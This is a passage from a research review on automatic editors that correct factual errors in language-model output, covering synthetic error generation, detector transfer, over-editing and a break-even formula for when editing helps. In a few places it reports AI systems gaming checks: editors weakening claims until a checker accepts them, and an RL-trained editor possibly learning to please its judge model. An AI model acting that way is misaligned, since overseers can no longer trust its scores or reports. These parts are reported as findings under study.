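CECoR corrupts only one step at a time, to keep the claim coherent. But in natural text, one error often leads to others, as in "The Second Punic War began in 218 BC and ended 27 years later, in 191 BC." The two false numbers agree with each other, so correcting only the end date would make the sentence contradict itself. PURR's data include some errors like this, such as the false figures for Dan Campbell's career that still add up, but its method doesn't ensure that they occur.

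In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) deliberately plant errors that depend on one another. Their system corrects image descriptions written by AI models. If a model mentions apples that aren't in the picture, it may go on to describe their position or colour, and those details are also false because there are no apples.

Wada and colleagues start with descriptions that annotators had found free of errors. OpenAI's o3-mini inserts several errors and records which ones depend on which. A program turns this record into a graph, with an arrow from each error to those that depend on it. It then removes errors at random, along with any that depend on them. In the example about the war, it could remove the false duration and keep the false date, or remove both. If it removed the apples, it would also remove their false colour and position. One description can produce several training examples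 this way, without leftover details about an object that the text no longer mentions. The full set has 20,000 examples.

ZINA also has six types of error, but they are suited to pictures: objects, attributes such as colour, numbers, visible text, relations, and facts such as a person's name. FAVA's invented, subjective and unverifiable types have no direct counterpart in ZINA. The mix of planted errors only roughly matches that of natural ones. For example, attribute errors make up 31.1% of natural errors but 15.8% of planted ones.

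ZINA uses a model with 72 billion parameters to find errors and suggest replacements, while a simple program copies the rest of the text to prevent accidental changes. ZINA found errors more accurately than GPT-4o, with an F1 score of 45.2 against 29.4. On a measure that compares the edited spans with the correct ones, it scored 44.0 against 24.9.

These results don't show whether the graph helped. The main ablation experiments changed the underlying model, the number of examples in the prompt and the step that reviews each suspected error, but none compared dependent errors with independent ones.

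### What an editor can learn from each design

An editor trained to fill in blanks learns to find an answer in the evidence, but something else has to locate the error. Swapped names, infilled phrases and LIFE's corruptions require the editor to locate the error too. Like PURR's data, they mostly give it practice in replacing one short phrase with another. CECoR's data can teach an editor to compare facts across a claim, and ZINA's can teach it to change several places together, but learning either skill may lead to larger edits.

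Few of these designs train an editor to leave correct text unchanged. Balachandran and colleagues deliberately include unchanged examples, while LIFE and CECoR filter out any claim identical to the original because they treat it as a failed corruption.

LIFE and CECoR also filter out most claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so their editors, like PURR, learn almost only from cases in which the evidence contains the answer. FAVA's training data include such claims, and the editor is trained to remove them. But every training example also includes the passage from which the correct text came. FAVA can therefore learn that a statement missing from a good source is probably unfounded, but it isn't trained to recognise when the search has failed to find one.

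## Do editors trained on planted errors repair real ones?

Editors trained on planted errors repair some natural ones, but probably far fewer than their scores on planted errors suggest. Part of the gap comes from the kinds of error that researchers plant and how often they plant them. A larger part may come from the evidence given to the editor, which nearly always contains the answer during training but often doesn't when the editor is used.

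### When two repairs are possible

An editor has to work out which correct text, *y*, lies behind a faulty text, *x*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reasoning from an effect back to its cause, gives the probability of each candidate:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *E*) ∝ *P*(*x* | *y*) × *P*(*y* | *E*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and divides by the total. *P*(*y* | *E*) is how plausible the candidate is given the evidence. *P*(*x* | *y*) describes the corruption process, meaning how often errors turn *y* into *x*. (This version assumes that the evidence has no influence on which error occurs.)

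The editor is trained on pairs of texts, not given these two quantities separately. With enough pairs, its outputs approach those the formula gives for the errors in the training data. If the generator makes different errors, the editor is using the wrong *P*(*x* | *y*).

Take the false sentence "The Second Punic War ended in 241 BC", with evidence that the First Punic War ended in 241 BC and the Second in 201 BC. An editor could change the date to 201 or change "Second" to "First". Both results are true, so let *P*(*y* | *E*) be 0.5 for each. Now suppose that 80% of the planted errors changed a date and 20% changed a name, and that this wrong date and this wrong name were equally likely choices. An editor that has learned this mix gives the date repair a probability of

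0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

But suppose the generator gets the name wrong in 70% of such cases and the date in only 30%. The editor still changes the date every time, so it turns 70% of these sentences into true statements about the wrong war. Checking attribution wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evidence supports both corrected versions.

The mismatch does little harm when the evidence settles the matter. If the editor can also see that the user asked about the First Punic War, the name repair might have a *P*(*y* | *E*) of 0.99. The same editor then gives it a probability of

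0.99 × 0.2 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 0.96

and makes the right change despite its training.

Real training sets have mismatches of this kind. Wrong entities and wrong relations are about equally common among FAVA's planted errors, but Llama 2 70B made about 20 times as many entity errors as relation errors. If a sentence says that the Second Punic War "ended in 218 BC", the year it began, an editor could change either the date or the verb. With everything else equal, repairing the date has a probability of 95% under Llama's mix of errors but only 52% under FAVA's, so an editor that had learned FAVA's mix would still change the date, but by a narrow margin.

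The formula also covers texts without errors, where *y* is the same as *x*. If every training text has an error, as in PURR's data, *P*(*x* | *y*) is zero for the unchanged text, and a perfect learner would change every text it was given. PURR does leave some texts unchanged, so real editors don't follow the formula that strictly. Still, the share of clean texts in the training data should affect how readily an editor makes changes.

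### Detectors that learned from planted errors

Belikova and Rykov place "semi-natural" errors between natural and planted ones. A model makes these errors itself after researchers have made them likely, for example by withholding a passage it needs. Belikova and Rykov warn that good scores on planted errors, which they call synthetic, may not carry over to natural ones, but they don't measure the difference.

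Most studies that measure whether training on planted errors carries over to real ones test detection, which is easier to evaluate because nobody has to write the corrections. Their results matter for editing too, because an editor has to detect an error before it can repair it, though it may still write the wrong replacement.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained detectors on news summaries with two kinds of planted error. They made the first kind with rules that swapped names, numbers and pronouns or inserted "not". For the second, they had a paraphrasing model rewrite each summary and used the model's tenth-best output, which was more likely than its best to contain a mistake. They then tested the detectors on summaries by real systems. The table gives accuracy averaged over correct and incorrect summaries, so guessing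 would score 50%.

| Training data | New planted errors | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based errors | over 90% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | over 90% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | not tested | at most 56% | 66–79% |

On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, training on planted errors was almost useless. Systems trained on XSum often add information that the article doesn't contain, and such additions made up 60% of the errors by the summariser BART. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from condensing several sentences into one. One summary put two boys from Delaware "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. Swapping one name for another is unlikely to produce that mistake.

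Both methods of planting errors also treated XSum's reference summaries as correct, although an earlier study had found unsupported content in about 75% of them. The detectors therefore probably learned to accept the kind of unsupported content that BART adds. Editors run the same risk whenever nobody checks the training texts that are assumed to be correct.

The detectors trained on 2,000 XSum summaries labelled for natural errors did best on XSum, but on CNN/Daily Mail they did worse than the detectors trained on planted errors. Performance depended on how closely the training errors resembled the test errors, and natural errors from another source could be a worse match than planted ones.

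These detectors are small models from 2021, but newer ones have similar trouble. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, ran seven detection methods on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the false or unsupported words. FAVA scored 0.76 out of 1 on one set of summaries but only 0.24 on FAVABench, the annotated model answers from the same project that produced FAVA. (Belikova and Rykov list FAVABench as synthetic, but the planted errors are in FAVA's training data.)

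FAVA's low score is partly due to the benchmark. No method scored above 0.33 on FAVABench, and GPT-5-mini, prompted to find the errors, scored only 0.26. Some of the labels are probably wrong too. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 review the errors that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely across all the test sets, and it attributed 64% of the misses to faulty human labels.

### How often errors occur

Huang and Lane also found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. PsiloQA, a detector trained on answers, 96% of which contained errors, flagged far too much text. It scored 0.55 on old summaries in which 47% of the words were wrong, but only 0.07 on answers to questions about a supplied passage, where 4% of the words in the answers were wrong.

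A detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset had the opposite problem. Errors were rare in its training summaries, and it scored 0.84 on new summaries from the same dataset but 0.32 and 0.36 on two sets with more errors. RAGTruth's errors came from real model output and were labelled by people, while PsiloQA's training errors were semi-natural. So the detectors reproduced the error rate of their training data, which was wrong for the new text, even though models had made the errors they were trained on.

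Prompted GPT-5-mini's scores varied least across the six kinds of task, perhaps because it had not been fitted to the error rate of any single training set. It averaged 0.50, just below the RAGTruth detector's 0.52, even though RAGTruth supplied all the texts for two of the six tasks.

An editor probably also learns how often to intervene from its training texts. PURR's all contain errors, whereas a fifth of FactEdit's have none. A designer could match the share of error-free texts to the share the generator produces, but would need to update it whenever the generator improved.

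Rare errors are a problem even for a detector that recognises them well. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find false statements about a scientific paper in its peer reviews, using human-written reviews in which a language model had planted errors. For a realistic test, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS machine learning conference and found 20 with a false statement.

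The best detector, a trained version of Qwen3-32B, flagged all 20. It also flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews without errors, a false positive rate of 22.1%. Its precision, the share of flagged reviews that really contained an error, was therefore

20 / (20 + 252) ≈ 7.4%

These figures are for whole reviews, so flagging a faulty review counted as a success even if the detector picked out the wrong sentence. With only 20 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 83%.

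On reviews from the same conference, half of which contained planted errors, the detector had a precision of 87% and a false positive rate of about 13%. The false positive rate was higher on the real reviews, but precision fell there mainly because only 1.7% of them contained errors. Even at a false positive rate of 13%, precision on the real reviews would have been only about 12%.

An editor that changed every review this detector flagged would alter 252 correct reviews along with the 20 faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without special training, would be much better at choosing which reviews to edit. It found 17 of the 20 faulty reviews and raised only three false alarms, a precision of 85%.

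Encouragingly, the HalluPeer detector recognised errors that human reviewers had made, even though it had seen only errors planted by a language model. The result doesn't show how well it would find errors that a language model makes without being asked to.

### Signs of planting

A model trained on planted errors could also learn to recognise signs of the editing instead of the errors themselves. One way to check is to test the model without the evidence it would need to identify an error. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, did this with a detector for errors in Sinhala-to-English translations. They had planted the errors by editing only the English, which might have left traces that the detector could learn to spot.

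The detector scored 0.970 with the Sinhala text available, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke removed the Sinhala or shuffled it among the translations, the score fell to chance, so the detector had been comparing the two texts. The same test would work for an editor. If an editor still restored the original wording when given irrelevant evidence, it would be relying on memory or on signs that the error was planted.

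Lin and colleagues trained their detector on errors planted by Qwen and tested it on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models. Its F1 scores changed by at most two percentage points, so it hadn't merely learned Qwen's style. But in every version of the data, people wrote the original sentences and a language model wrote the false ones, so the detector could still have improved its scores by spotting machine-written sentences.

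In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) suspects that many detectors benefit from such traces. He used models that turn texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar wording and subject matter are close together. For each question, he checked whether the right answer was closer to the question than a wrong answer was, which would happen half the time by chance.

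The right answer was closer in 88–97% of cases when the wrong answers came from HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request. For 212 other questions, a person who didn't know the right answers made up the wrong ones from memory, and the rate was 69–78%. Marín concludes that high scores on HaluEval most likely reflect traces left in the answers by the instruction to write something false.

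As a control, he asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write false answers to the same 212 questions, and the rate was 73–76%, about the same as for the human answers. If the instruction to write false answers left a strong trace, Claude's answers should have been easier to detect than the human ones, so the difference more likely comes from HaluEval's questions or from how ChatGPT answered them. All the human answers came from one person, so they may not be typical.

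Marín's method had the most difficulty with wrong answers that keep the form of the right one, such as "Sydney" for "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. Many planted errors are of this kind, so they aren't necessarily easier to detect than natural errors, at least for a method without access to evidence.

Planted errors may be too isolated, however. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) collected false citations from real papers and also made their own, many of them by altering correct citations. The false citations from real papers usually had several defects, while those made by alteration rarely did. An editor trained on one error at a time may correct the year of an invented reference and leave its other errors in place.

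Kim and colleagues also found that access to citation databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more false citations (97%, up from 84%) but made it wrongly flag more correct ones (48%, up from 41%). It tended to treat a single failed search as proof that a citation was false. An editor trained only on examples with good evidence could easily make the same mistake.

### From detection to correction

An editor that detects errors well doesn't necessarily correct them well. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) measured both skills on planted errors. They trained one copy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on FAVA's data and another on answers about company finances in which they had planted errors. They compared these with two prompted OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three judge models scored how well the edited texts agreed with the source, and the table gives the range of their scores.

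| Model | FAVA errors: detection (F1) | FAVA errors: score after editing | Finance errors: detection (F1) | Finance errors: score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 34–41 | – | 40–44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 82.3 | 64–70 | 77.8 | 40–42 |
| o3, prompted | 89.7 | 90–95 | 90.3 | 90–95 |
| Phi-4, trained | 92.1 | 81–85 | 97.5 | 85–91 |

Phi-4 was better than o3 at detecting whether a text contained an error, but o3's corrections scored higher in five of the six comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini detected most of the faulty finance answers but failed to improve them. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weak numerical reasoning, since the finance questions often require multi-step calculations.

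Trained Phi-4 did well here, but it had learned from errors planted in the same way as those in the test. Editors have made much smaller improvements to natural text. One way to compare them is to ask how much of the distance to a perfect score each editor covered:

share of shortfall removed = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Phi-4's edits raised one judge's score for texts with FAVA's planted errors from 34.4 to 85.1, closing 77% of the gap to 100. FAVA's own edits closed only 10% of the gap to a perfect FActScore on ChatGPT's biographies. PURR's edits closed between 16% and 27% of the gap to perfect attribution on its three test sets.

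This comparison is rough because the editors, texts and scores all differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the evidence each editor was given. Phi-4 received passages that contained the right answer, while FAVA and PURR relied on passages found by a search. Chen and colleagues traced most of PURR's failures to that search.

### Human-written errors and imperfect evidence

CECoR, the editor for claims that combine several facts, gives a better comparison because Zhu and colleagues changed one condition at a time. They used CECoR's own method to plant the errors in the HOVER test, so high scores there show only that the editor can undo familiar corruption. But in FECDATA, people wrote the false claims. FEVEROUS is another set of claims that need several pieces of evidence. The table shows scores assigned by GPT-4o-mini, with LIFE, the older method of planting errors, for comparison.

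| Test | Training and evidence | LIFE | CECoR, T5 | CECoR, Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FECDATA | Trained on claims from FECDATA | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| FECDATA | Trained on claims from HOVER | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| FECDATA | Retrieved evidence | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| HOVER | Selected evidence | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| HOVER | Retrieved evidence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| FEVEROUS | Selected evidence | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
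| FEVEROUS | Retrieved evidence | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

CECoR had no special difficulty with errors written by people. Its T5 version scored 0.52 on FECDATA's human-written errors, higher than on the errors its own method planted in HOVER, though FECDATA's claims are also simpler. When it trained on HOVER's claims instead of FECDATA's, its FECDATA score fell by about a fifth, to 0.41, while LIFE's fell by more than two fifths. This suggests that CECoR's more varied errors prepare an editor better for unfamiliar claims, but both datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the change between them is modest.

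Worse evidence often caused larger drops in scores. In the retrieved-evidence tests, the editors were trained and tested with three paragraphs per claim, found by searching the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Zhu and colleagues describe the losses as moderate, which is fair for SARI, but the judge's scores on FEVEROUS fell by half even though the kind of error hadn't changed. Evidence retrieved for a chatbot's answer might be worse still, because the search has to cover the whole web and may find nothing relevant.

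Another way to prepare an editor for real errors is to train it on them. This is hard with ordinary training because every false text needs a corrected version. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by scoring whatever correction the editor produces:

reward = agreement with the evidence + similarity to the original + fluency

After training CECoR on planted errors, Zhu and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning on false claims from fact-checking datasets. They call these claims "naturally occurring". The claims are more varied than CECoR's own corruptions, but they are not errors made by a language model, which are the ones the editor needs to repair.

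Zhu and colleagues tested two sizes of editor on HOVER and FEVEROUS with three judges, and scores rose after reinforcement learning in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the one-billion-parameter editor on HOVER, whose score fell slightly according to Gemini but rose sharply according to GPT-4o-mini, which had also given the rewards during training. The average gain was 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.09 with the other two judges. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have helped, but by less than half as much as GPT-4o-mini's scores imply.

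The human-written claims may not have caused the gain. Zhu and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning on planted errors, so the extra training and the new kind of reward could explain all of it.

On FECDATA, the effect on the three-billion-parameter editor looks suspicious. GPT-4o-mini's score for it rose from 0.49 to 0.94, but its SARI fell from 72.65 to 55.84, slightly below the score for unchanged text, because its wording moved much further from the reference corrections. The editor may have made good corrections in different words, or it may have learned to write text that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. No outside judge scored this test to help distinguish the two.

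The method could still be useful with a better reward. Because it doesn't need corrected versions of the answers, a developer could collect false answers from the generator and train the editor on the errors it will need to correct. The reward would have to come from reliable evidence, since an editor rewarded for agreeing with an inaccurate passage would learn to repeat the passage's mistakes.

### New subjects and new generators

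Training an editor on one subject may not prepare it for another. Tan and colleagues don't test this directly, because they trained separate editors for FAVA's general topics and for finance. However, GPT-4.1 mini roughly doubled the scores of the texts with FAVA's errors and left those of the finance texts almost unchanged, which hints at the difficulty of moving between subjects.

Detectors have been tested across subjects more often. The company Vectara reports a balanced accuracy of 74–77% for its detector, a figure that Marín repeats. When Lin and colleagues ran Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open on peer reviews with planted errors, it classified 51% of whole reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and 64% of single sentences. Unlike comparing a summary with a short article, checking a review can require evidence from several parts of a long technical paper.

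Even a change in the form of the evidence can make a detector less reliable. In Huang and Lane's tests, AlignScore, a detector trained on ordinary text, scored 0.75 on biographies but 0.29 when the evidence was a structured data record. It flagged many correct sentences, probably because it had not been trained on such records. An editor trained on web passages could have similar trouble with a table of company accounts.

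Models transfer much more easily between similar sources. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on reviews from one machine learning conference and tested it on reviews from another, where it did nearly as well as a detector trained on that conference's own reviews. The planted errors and writing style were much the same in both sets.

Tests of PURR and FAVA give some direct evidence of how editors perform on new generators. PURR improved answers from both PaLM and LaMDA without training on either model's errors. FAVA helped the two Alpaca models more than ChatGPT, which had planted some of FAVA's training errors, perhaps because the weaker models made more obvious errors. All these generators date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how well editors correct the subtler errors of current models.

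Editors trained on planted errors may be most useful for current models that search the web. In the HalluHard benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 with search rarely gave a faulty reference for its claims about research, but the sources it cited didn't support many of those claims. An editor doesn't need to search in these cases, because the model has already cited a page. If the page gives the right figure or name, the task closely resembles PURR's training. If the page doesn't cover the claim, the editor has to delete the claim or look elsewhere, which PURR's training hardly prepares it to do.

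## What harm can local edits do?

An edit can correct one phrase but leave unchanged a later sentence that relied on the old wording. It can also be based on misleading evidence, or change text that was already correct.

### Conclusions that relied on the error

One StrategyQA question asks whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five. A language model answered that Homer has five fingers, so one hand is enough. RARR, the prompted editor that Gao and colleagues built, found an article saying that he has only four and changed the number to match. But it kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand, so the answer was still wrong and the text now contradicted itself. Attribution improved anyway, because the evidence supports the new number.

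RARR's edits lowered the accuracy of StrategyQA answers by up to 2.6%. Gao and colleagues give two possible reasons, which are that the search returned misleading evidence and that RARR doesn't revise later steps after it corrects an earlier one. The test had 150 passages, so the drop is only about four answers and could also be due to chance.

Deleting errors one at a time causes similar trouble. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to find and add two coordinates, *p* and *q*. It correctly finds that *p* is 8 but gets −16.5 for *q* instead of −21.5, so its sum is −8.5 instead of −13.5. An editor that corrected only *q* would leave the wrong sum. An earlier filter, which judged each step separately, removed the false steps but also a true one that calculated the slope of a line. The next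 step no longer made sense because it used that slope.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o link each step to the earlier steps it depends on. Their filter keeps a step only if it also keeps everything the step depends on. On mathematical problems, they reached 90% factuality by this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. But a filter can only delete, so in the example it would leave the problem unsolved.

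An editor must find the passages that depend on a change before it can revise them. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) maps which parts of a document refer to or rely on others. Before an edit, it gives the model the passages that the target passage relies on and those that rely on the target. Afterwards, it checks for broken references and mismatched terms. Across six models, this raised average consistency to 76%, from 57% when the model was simply given the whole document. The test mostly covered structural links, such as paragraphs that describe a figure whose caption has changed, so the gain may be different for chains of factual reasoning.

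Another remedy is to discard the old reasoning and work out the conclusion again. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) collect source passages while a model investigates a question, then give only the question and the passages to a fresh call of the same model. When asked for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham, the fresh call named his mother's sister. A method that retries after reflecting on its failures named his mother in all five attempts, although it had found the passages that identify her sister.

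On three sets of questions that require several facts, the fresh call's answers overlapped more with the correct ones than did those of a method that checks and refines each step. The gain was 11 to 29 points, with about five model calls per question instead of 35. For the Homer answer, a model would receive the question and the article and write a new conclusion. This would lower the preservation score, since more of the text changes.

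### Evidence that misleads

An editor can also replace a true statement with a false one. In Gao and colleagues' test, one answer correctly gave NBC as the channel that aired the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* from 1988 to 1992. The search returned an accurate page about the programme, but the page advertised much later reruns on MeTV. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV and kept the dates, so the edited sentence gave the wrong channel for the original broadcast.

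A second search can sometimes prevent this. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that proofread Chinese professional writing for both language and factual errors. One paragraph contained government statistics, including a regional figure of 136. Two search results agreed with that figure and another gave 123. The system, an agent that can decide to search again, did so, found that the source giving 123 was outdated, and left the paragraph alone.

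But agents didn't do better overall than a single round of searching and correcting. The agent corrected factual errors better with DeepSeek-V3.2, where the F1 score rose from 46 to 49, but worse with the other three large models. With GLM-4.7, the score fell from 63 to 53.

Restricting the search to suitable sources also helps a little. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim against passages from European guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix the claims GPT-4.1 mini had rejected. The researchers reviewed by hand all 606 claims rejected in the first pass and found that only 284 (47%) contradicted the guidelines. Another 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

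When the search covered only the relevant section of the relevant guideline, the share of rejected claims that were actually wrong rose from 47% to 51%. Narrowing the search this way requires knowing in advance where the answer should be, which is realistic for a doctor consulting one guideline but not for a general chatbot.

### Errors with nothing to put in their place

Some errors have no correct substitute. Mishra and colleagues give the example of *The Messi Diaries*, a book that a model invented. An editor that has only learned to swap names might replace the title with that of a real book, but the sentence would probably still be false. The editor has to delete the claim or mark it as unsupported. Invented things accounted for between 9.5% and 17.4% of the errors by the three models in their study.

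RARR tends to keep claims that it can't support. Deleting them all would also be risky, because a search can fail to find evidence for a true claim. It seems sensible to delete a claim only when there is good evidence that what it describes doesn't exist, and to mark it when the search has found nothing. Before deleting a sentence, the editor also needs to check whether later sentences rely on it.

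Editors sometimes weaken a claim until it passes the checker. In Masimov and colleagues' study, the 606 rejections came from 160 distinct claims, and 36 of these were kept in a weaker form. Only eight of the 36 had contradicted the guidelines, while 17 agreed with them and 11 had support from other medical sources. Weakening a claim rarely makes it false, but here it mostly removed information from claims that were already acceptable.

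### Changing text that was already right

Kai and colleagues measured over-editing by giving their systems paragraphs without errors, so the ideal number of edits was zero. Among the systems for which they report a figure, an agent running on GLM-4.7 edited least, making 0.15 edits per 100 characters, or about 0.7 in a paragraph of average length. A system running on DeepSeek-V3.2 that corrected language in a first pass and facts in a second made more than five edits per paragraph.

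Many of these edits changed only the style, often with the stated reason that the new wording was "more formal" or "more standard". Such changes don't make a text less true, but a reviewer has to pick out the factual edits among them.

Over-editing is easy to miss when a test checks only the result. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines 8,195 code repairs that passed their tests. A manual check of 100 correct repairs with unusually large changes found that most were over-edited, rather than just valid alternative fixes.

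Unnecessary edits to factual claims are more serious. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the cardiology guidelines, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. Corrections had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 known errors left in the final answers.

### When does an editor do more harm than good?

As in Zhang's test of models that revise their own answers, whether an editor helps overall depends on how often the generator errs. Let *h* be the share of claims that are false, *r* the share of false claims that the editor detects, and *f* the share of detected errors that it fixes. Let *n* be the share of true claims that it spoils. After editing, the share of false claims is

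*h*(1 − *rf*) + (1 − *h*)*n*

The first term is the errors that the editor missed or failed to fix, and the second is the errors it introduced. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the editor detects 70% of errors, fixes 80% of those and spoils 2% of true claims. If 20% of a weak generator's claims are false, editing lowers this to

0.20 × (1 − 0.56) + 0.80 × 0.02 = 10.4%

If only 2% of a strong generator's claims are false, the same editor raises the share to

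0.02 × (1 − 0.56) + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 2.8%

The editor breaks even when the errors it fixes, *hrf*, equal the errors it introduces, (1 − *h*)*n*. Solving for *h* gives

*h* = *n* / (*n* + *rf*) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 3.4%

Below this error rate, leaving the text alone is better. The next table shows how different improvements to the editor would move this break-even point.

| Editor | Break-even error rate |
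|---|---|
| As above | 3.4% |
| Detects every error | 2.4% |
| Detects and fixes every error | 2.0% |
| Spoils 1% of true claims instead of 2% | 1.8% |
| Spoils 0.2% of true claims | 0.4% |

Halving the damage to true claims lowers the break-even point more than perfect detection and repair would. Developers who use an editor with an accurate generator should therefore work mainly on preventing needless edits.

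The damage can be much greater than 2% when the evidence conflicts. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues mixed misinformation into the evidence, FactCorrector changed the meaning of 13% of true claims with one model and 40% with another. A changed claim isn't always false, but if all of them were, the 13% rate would put the break-even point at about 19%, with the other numbers unchanged.

Balachandran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran FactEdit on news summaries from five systems. The table gives factuality scores from Ent-DAE, an automatic checker. The last column gives the scores when FactEdit changed only the summaries that another checker, FactCC, had flagged.

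| System that wrote the summaries | Unedited | All edited | Only flagged ones edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 93.1 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| BertSum | 82.3 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| BART | 72.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Bottom-up summariser | 70.3 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 29.7 | 48.0 | 54.3 |

Editing every summary helped the three systems with the lowest scores and harmed the two with the highest. Editing only flagged summaries did better in every case, but it still made the most factual system's summaries slightly worse.

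In the cardiology study of a more recent system, Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but they counted only claims that GPT-4.1 mini still rejected at the end. They also had a doctor check 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. From her results, they estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 95 to 963.

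Adding these to the 284 errors found in the first pass suggests that about 4.9% of all claims were false and that the checker caught 39% of them. Rewriting fully corrected 64% of the distinct errors and spoiled at most 0.3% of true claims. According to the formula, editing reduced the share of false claims from about 4.9% to 4.0%. If the checker missed only 95 errors, the share fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. The break-even point was about 1% or lower, so editing helped, but probably by much less than the tenfold reduction Masimov and colleagues describe.

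### Making fewer needless changes

Clean examples in the training data aren't enough to prevent needless edits. FactEdit was trained with them and still harmed summaries from the two most factual systems.

Another approach is to produce several corrections and keep only the edits that most of them share. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a test in which a small Llama model corrected each sentence eight times. In one sentence, the model's usual output correctly changed "start" to "starts", but also replaced the American spelling "traveling" with the British one and added irrelevant text at the end. When an edit had to appear in at least seven of the eight corrections, only the change to "starts" remained. This strict rule also blocked some correct edits, but the overall score improved.

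Voting may work less well for facts, because a checker can make the same mistake every time. Masimov and colleagues checked claims using four search set-ups. Of the claims rejected under just one set-up, 26% were real errors. That rose to 56% for claims rejected under all four, so almost half of the unanimous rejections were still wrong.

A different model can catch some of these repeated mistakes. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 606 rejected claims and marked 383 as wrong, of which 234 were real errors. Editing only those 383 would have avoided more than half of the needless edits but missed 50 of the 284 real errors. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have missed some of its own errors. A model from another company might do better.

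A system can also rewrite the text first and then choose which edits to keep. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) tests this on text from scanned documents. When Qwen3-8B was given the exact location of each error and had to replace only those parts, it raised the error score from 0.028 to 0.056. It worked better to let the model rewrite the whole passage and then undo every change that didn't touch a known error. In practice, nobody knows where all the errors are, so a separate program has to predict which changes to undo. With factual text, that program would need to treat linked edits as one. Otherwise, it might keep the edit about Homer's four fingers but undo the corrected conclusion.

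Checking the text again after an edit is useful, but the original checker may stop flagging a claim only because it has become vaguer. In the cardiology study, GPT-4.1 mini flagged nothing further in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the search set-up, although some answers still contained errors. A second check by GPT-5.4 helped to locate these. Of the accepted claims that GPT-5.4 flagged, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of the others, so a person with limited time could start with the flagged claims.

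### Editing the same text repeatedly

If *r*, *f* and *n* stay the same, running an editor repeatedly moves the error rate towards the break-even point rather than zero. With the illustrative numbers above, three passes lower an error rate of 20% to 4.7% and raise one of 2% to 3.3%, and further passes bring both towards 3.4%. Real editors may do worse, because the errors that survive the first pass are probably the hardest to detect.

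Even edits that have nothing to do with facts can damage a document over time. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Each task was paired with a second one that reversed it, so a perfect model would return the original document. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merged them back in date order.

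After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents were on average 81% similar to the originals. Claude Opus 4.6's were 73% similar and GPT-5.4's were 72% similar. These models date from early 2026, and results were improving quickly. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT-5.4, scored 15%. The best models of late 2026 probably do less damage. The tasks also required reorganising whole documents, which is riskier than correcting a date.

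About 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. With GPT-5.4, 14% of documents had a drop this large in the first round trip, and 55% had had at least one by the tenth. Checking the first few edits therefore provides little evidence about whether later ones are safe.

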